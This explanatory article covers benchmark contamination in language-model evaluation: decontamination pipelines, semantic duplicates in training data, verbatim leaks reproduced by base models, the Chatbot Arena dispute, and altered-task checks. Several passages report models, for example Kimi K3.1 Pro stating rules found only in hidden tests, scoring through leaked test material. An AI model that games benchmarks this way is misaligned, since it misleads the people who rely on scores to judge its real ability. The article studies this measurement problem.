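In 2026, NVIDIA used a more elaborate version of the decontaminator on the post-training data for its Nemotron 3.5 models, which is used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its researchers cited the 2023 paper when discussing leaks that string matching misses. Their pipeline selects candidates by both n-gram overlap and embedding similarity, so it can catch both paraphrases and verbatim copies inside long documents. It sends a pair to the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, only if at least one score passes a threshold. This reduces the number of judge calls but brings back the risk that a fixed threshold misses a copy.

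The judge picks one of six labels and rates from 0 to 4 how unfair an advantage the training item would give. One label covers problems that share a method with the test item and differ only in surface details or numbers, a case Yang and colleagues left open. NVIDIA treats such problems as contamination and removes them if the rating is 3 or higher. It keeps items that share only a topic or a format with the test item.

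The pipeline removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data. These samples matched 1,808 questions, or 6.0% of those in the 30 benchmarks checked. About a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a selection from MATH, had a match. Some of these problems appeared in the data translated into Chinese and changed to ask for a number derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator.

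To test the pipeline, the researchers altered every question in two benchmarks in 13 ways and at four strengths, then mixed in unaltered questions from other benchmarks in the same field. The judge caught 87.5% of the altered items from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and 79.1% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unaltered questions. The unaltered questions were a harder test for false positives than the random pairs used in 2023, though they still came from different benchmarks.

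Detection rates depended heavily on how an item was altered. The next table counts an item as detected if n-grams, embeddings or the judge matched it to its source.

| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| More general version of the problem | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Random words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |

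The lowest rates are partly an effect of the test, because some items were altered so heavily that their source question was no longer identifiable. The pipeline missed 3% to 7% of paraphrases, the kind of leak used in the Llama-rephraser experiment.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used string matching for its open models. The team adapted the Allen Institute for AI's tool, introduced in *Olmo 3* (2025), to search for shared runs of eight tokens. The tool gives more weight to rare runs and scores questions, answers and passages separately. The team deleted 88,625 documents, most of them near-exact copies. MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, accounted for 84.6% of the matches. The team says that a paraphrased or translated benchmark item "will not be found."

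The two teams had different amounts of data to check. NVIDIA's figures imply about 23 million post-training samples, while the K2 Team searched all its training data, including a pre-training collection of 22 trillion tokens for most of its models. String matching takes much less computation at that scale. But models wrote about 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pre-training data, and the collection also includes question-and-answer pairs translated from English into nine languages. Such material is especially likely to contain reworded and translated test items.

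## What does the result mean for trusting benchmark scores today?

Spiesberger and colleagues wanted to test a more realistic leak than the one in the 2023 experiment, so they first measured how many problems in a real training corpus are equivalent to test problems.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3

They chose Olmo 3 because its training data is public. They searched all of its post-training data and a random 1% of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test problem, they drew candidates from the 0.1% of training items with the most similar embeddings and used a Gemini model to check whether each was a semantic duplicate. They then used a stronger Gemini model to recheck the pairs the first one accepted.

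They found a semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems in a benchmark drawn from Codeforces contests. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its match in the training data performs the same task by a different method. Many people would write such an exercise without having seen the test, as with the Fibonacci function in the 2023 scan.

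These rates aren't comparable to the 8% to 19% that Yang and colleagues reported for HumanEval. The 2026 definition of a duplicate is broader, the benchmarks are different, and the search checked many more candidates, up to 100 per problem from each training dataset. If only the closest match counts, the Codeforces figure drops from 75.9% to 28.4%.

A deep search also gives the judge more chances to accept a false match. In a check on 190 hand-labelled pairs, the first judge accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. If the second check reduced that to 1%, a problem with 100 candidates and no real duplicate would still have a 63% chance of at least one false match. This hardly matters for MBPP, where about 40% of the candidates were duplicates, but it makes the Codeforces figure less reliable. The true share could also be higher, because the judge missed some real duplicates and the search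 left out 99% of the pre-training data.

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran seven published or standard decontamination methods on the duplicate pairs. GPT-4's 50-character check did best, removing 6.5% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. Together, the seven methods removed 10.9% and 0.6%. These low rates are unsurprising because the Olmo team had already filtered its data for overlapping text. None of the methods used an LLM judge, so the result doesn't apply to tools such as the LLM decontaminator.

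### Higher scores on questions that had not leaked

To measure how such duplicates affect scores, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of half a benchmark and tested it on both halves. The result was clearest on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy on both halves rose from 66% to 86–88% with either kind of training data, but stayed at 65–69% after training on similar texts that were not duplicates.

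The model can't have memorized answers to the half it never saw, so it must have learned something about MuSR puzzles in general. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow generalization" if it extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Some of this gain may have come from the worked solutions in the training data, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. Gains were larger when a better model wrote the solutions.

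For a more realistic dose, they started from the MBPP search. If 40% of the top 0.1% of matches are duplicates, each test problem has about

$$0.40 \times 0.001 = 0.0004,$$

or 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples. They applied this rate to MuSR by taking 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replacing 500 of them with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 test items. Another 125 items were held out. The table shows how far each model then outscored a version trained only on ordinary examples, in percentage points after ten epochs.

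| Model | Items with duplicates in training | Held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

The amount of duplication is less natural than it looks. The rate comes from MBPP, whose exercises are common on the web, but the search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. All 125 items had duplicates at once, so the duplicates made up 5% of the training set, and the models went through that set ten times. After five epochs, the contaminated Olmo 3 had no advantage over the clean version on held-out items. Its later lead came partly from the clean version getting worse, falling from 57.4% to 51.0%.

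The evidence that the gain is shallow is also weak. The control test was TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28% and random guessing scores about 24%. A model that scores near chance on a test may show no improvement on it even if its reasoning has improved.

The effect also did not appear on every benchmark. Semantic duplicates brought almost no gain on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. But that comparison has a problem, because Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data already contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test word for word. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

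### Leaks can fade

Benchmark questions that leak into the training data early may have no effect by the end of training. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues trained small models from scratch for *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), inserting exact copies of benchmark questions between 4 and 144 times. They measured the amount of training relative to the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 tokens of training data per parameter.

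A model with 774 million parameters, trained on the Chinchilla amount of data, scored 49.2% on held-out questions and 64.8% on questions it had seen four times. But developers now often train on more than ten times that amount. When Bordt and colleagues trained a smaller model on 15 times the Chinchilla amount, even 12 copies of the questions made no measurable difference. In another run, they inserted all the copies early, and the effect of even 144 copies disappeared after a long stretch of training on clean data.

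The same thing happened in a larger model, OLMo-7B. Inserting four benchmarks four times each raised its scores by 17 points on average, and 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that the effect of contamination faded, although the effect of 144 copies stayed statistically significant.

This is good evidence that a stray copy of a test question in a huge pre-training corpus often does no harm. It is less reassuring about fine-tuning data such as CodeAlpaca, because little new training data follows it. The effect also didn't fade completely when Bordt and colleagues kept reusing the same 100 million tokens. Questions spread evenly through training left a stronger effect than questions bunched at the beginning or end. Equivalent versions of a common exercise are likely to be spread out this way, and Spiesberger and colleagues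 found duplicates of MBPP problems in every Olmo 3 dataset they searched. However, Bordt and colleagues tested only exact copies, so their results don't show how quickly the effect of rewordings fades.

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) report another reassuring result in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. Their detector measures how confidently a model predicts the text of a test item, first alone and then after another item from the same test. The extra item usually raises confidence if the test is new to the model and often lowers it if the model has memorized the test. The contamination score is the share of items for which confidence falls. Training on cropped or otherwise altered MMLU questions also raised this score, so rewording doesn't easily defeat the detector.

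Most of the more than 40 recent models checked had contamination scores well below 80%, the level treated as a warning sign, and the largest models generally scored very low. Training on a whole benchmark, as in the Llama-rephraser experiment, therefore seems to have been uncommon among them. Smaller leaks are harder to rule out, because clean datasets can score up to about 60%.

Failing to detect a leak is generally weak evidence that there was none. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) looked for signs of familiarity in models' internal activations, but the method failed to flag even models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated.

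### Verbatim leaks in 2026

Some developers still release models that have plainly trained on test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test of four public base models, which have been pre-trained but not fine-tuned. The researchers gave each model several solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any options and the reference answer exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

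When given the GSM-8K test question about Janet's ducks, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered 18 dollars, then wrote the next two questions in the test set with their worked solutions, though neither question was in its prompt. On HumanEval, it reproduced one problem complete with the original's misspelling "examble". The researchers also recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong.

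| Base model | HumanEval problems reproduced | Average score | Average with leaked items counted wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The adjusted figure is not an estimate of its ability, however, because the model could probably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. On GSM-8K, its score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but 80.1% of the questions had leaked, so only 19.9% could still earn credit. ERNIE got

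$$\frac{17.2}{19.9} \approx 86\%$$

of those right, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. If the remaining questions were clean and equally hard, its score without the leak would be about 86%. That may be too generous, since the model could have trained on those questions without reproducing them exactly.

Like string matching, the probe misses training on reworded questions, because a model trained that way would probably continue with reworded questions, which the probe doesn't count. DeepSeek's loss of 1.5 points is evidence against heavy verbatim leakage, but it doesn't rule out the kind of training that produced Llama-rephraser.

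Fine-tuned models also show signs of leaked test material. Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades command-line tasks with tests that the model can't see. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but gives no vocal ranges. When researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving tasks, it also stated rules found only in the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so on one. A model might guess the vocal ranges from a music textbook, but the increase between versions is harder to explain that way.

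### Fresh exams

Yang and colleagues recommended better decontamination and fresh exams that are used only once. A model can't have trained on a question, or a reworded copy of it, if the question was written after the model's training ended. Using fresh exams doesn't require searching the training data, so it also works for models whose data is secret.

Once fresh questions are public, later models may be trained on them, and scores from different exams are comparable only if the exams are equally hard. Regularly adding new questions is one way to address the first problem. LiveCodeBench and LiveBench both launched in 2024 with plans to keep adding recent questions, and Spiesberger and colleagues recommend continuously refreshing benchmarks or drawing questions at random from a growing pool.

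New questions don't remove every source of inflation. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five things that can give a model an unearned advantage:

- the test item itself, in any wording;
- the document from which someone wrote the item;
- the later outcome of an event that the item asks the model to predict;
- the general pattern of the test's questions;
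- the answer, if the model finds it during the test, for example by searching the web.

Keeping a test private only keeps the test items themselves out of training data. If an examiner writes a new medical question from a published case report, a model that trained on the report may still recall the answer. Patterns in the training data can also raise scores, as happened on the held-out half of MuSR, where scores rose even though the training data contained no copies of those items. A new Codeforces problem may also have an equivalent in old training data, and Spiesberger and colleagues found such duplicates more often for easier problems.

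Readers usually can't tell which of these problems a developer has dealt with. Angulo and colleagues had two people code 41 documents that report or discuss evaluations, and none addressed all five. The coders often disagreed about when a category applied, so the audit's more detailed figures are less reliable.

### Chatbot Arena

Yang and colleagues also pointed to Chatbot Arena, which their own group ran. Visitors to the site write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site has no fixed list of questions that could leak. But it measures which answers people prefer, and people can prefer a wrong answer.

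In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that developers could still tune their models to the Arena. They examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models and found that some companies had privately tested many versions before choosing which to release. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If a company publishes only the highest of many noisy scores, luck will have raised that score.

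Companies also receive prompts and votes from the Arena, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. They fine-tuned a model with different amounts of Arena data. When that data made up 70% of the training mix, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the Arena, and they disclosed this.

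LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena says that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It estimates that choosing among 50 versions gives an advantage of about 11 rating points after 3,000 votes, and says this shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It also objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so a higher score there does not show that a model would rate higher on the Arena.

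The two sides agree that companies could test several versions and that the Arena published scores only for publicly available models. They disagree mainly about how extensive the private testing was and whether it was fair. LMArena is right that new votes will correct a score that was high by luck. But they won't correct for training on Arena data, because the new prompts come from the same kind of visitors. The ArenaHard experiment shows that a model can get much better at Arena-style prompts without training on the test prompts themselves, though it doesn't show how large that effect is on the live site. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the same concern about models that fit the formats and subjects popular on the Arena.

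LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 votes had come in after release.

### Altered tasks and control benchmarks

MaxxBench (2026) applies the idea behind the altered question about Janet's ducks to coding agents, models that carry out programming tasks on their own. It changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, for example by asking for lowercase filenames.

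DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the software projects involved, which limits contamination, as the research group Epoch AI notes. Yet *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

They read the drops as a sign that models may be overfitted to particular benchmarks, but the altered tasks could also be harder. That would explain why two models from different companies lost similar amounts, with a difference of 2.5 points, or about two tasks out of 89. Testing a model known to be uncontaminated would help settle this, because its loss on the altered tasks would show how much harder they are. Even if a drop does come from familiarity with the original tasks, it doesn't show whether the model trained on those tasks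 or on many similar ones.

Altered tasks are most useful if testers choose the changes before seeing any scores, and if the changes don't affect the difficulty, as with new names or numbers. Angulo and colleagues recommend this, and also recommend publishing both the original and altered scores with their margins of error. A large drop on the altered tasks suggests that the model relied on familiar details. If there is no drop, the model is unlikely to have simply recalled the answers, but it may still have learned a method that works only on that type of question.

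A control benchmark tests for that narrower kind of learning. Spiesberger and colleagues advise developers to report the main test alongside a second test from the same field on which the model scores well above chance. If a model improves only on the main test, the gain is probably shallow.

Improvement on both tests is harder to interpret. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP also raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, the control, from 55.3% to 67.0%. The model may have become better at short Python exercises in general, or the two tests may be so similar that training for one also prepares the model for the other. The control may also have leaked into the training data, so HumanEval, which ERNIE reproduced almost in full, would be a poor choice for many models.

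### Inflated scores and real abilities

A model can have real ability even if a leak has inflated its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro still completed about two thirds of the altered coding tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that benchmark gains are partly shallow, "not that they are illusory," and warn against using their work to debunk language models. They also take seriously the objection that developers may want to cover every common task in training. Someone who needs short Python functions benefits from a model trained on thousands of them, even if its score is a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar problems.

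Even an uncontaminated score does not guarantee that a model is useful. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the automatic grading of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software issues, with the judgement of people who maintain such software. They would have rejected many of the solutions that passed. METR does not treat this as a fixed limit on the models' abilities, since better prompting or human feedback might improve the solutions. But a pass rate of 60% on that test does not mean that a model can resolve 60% of real issues, even if none of the test has leaked.
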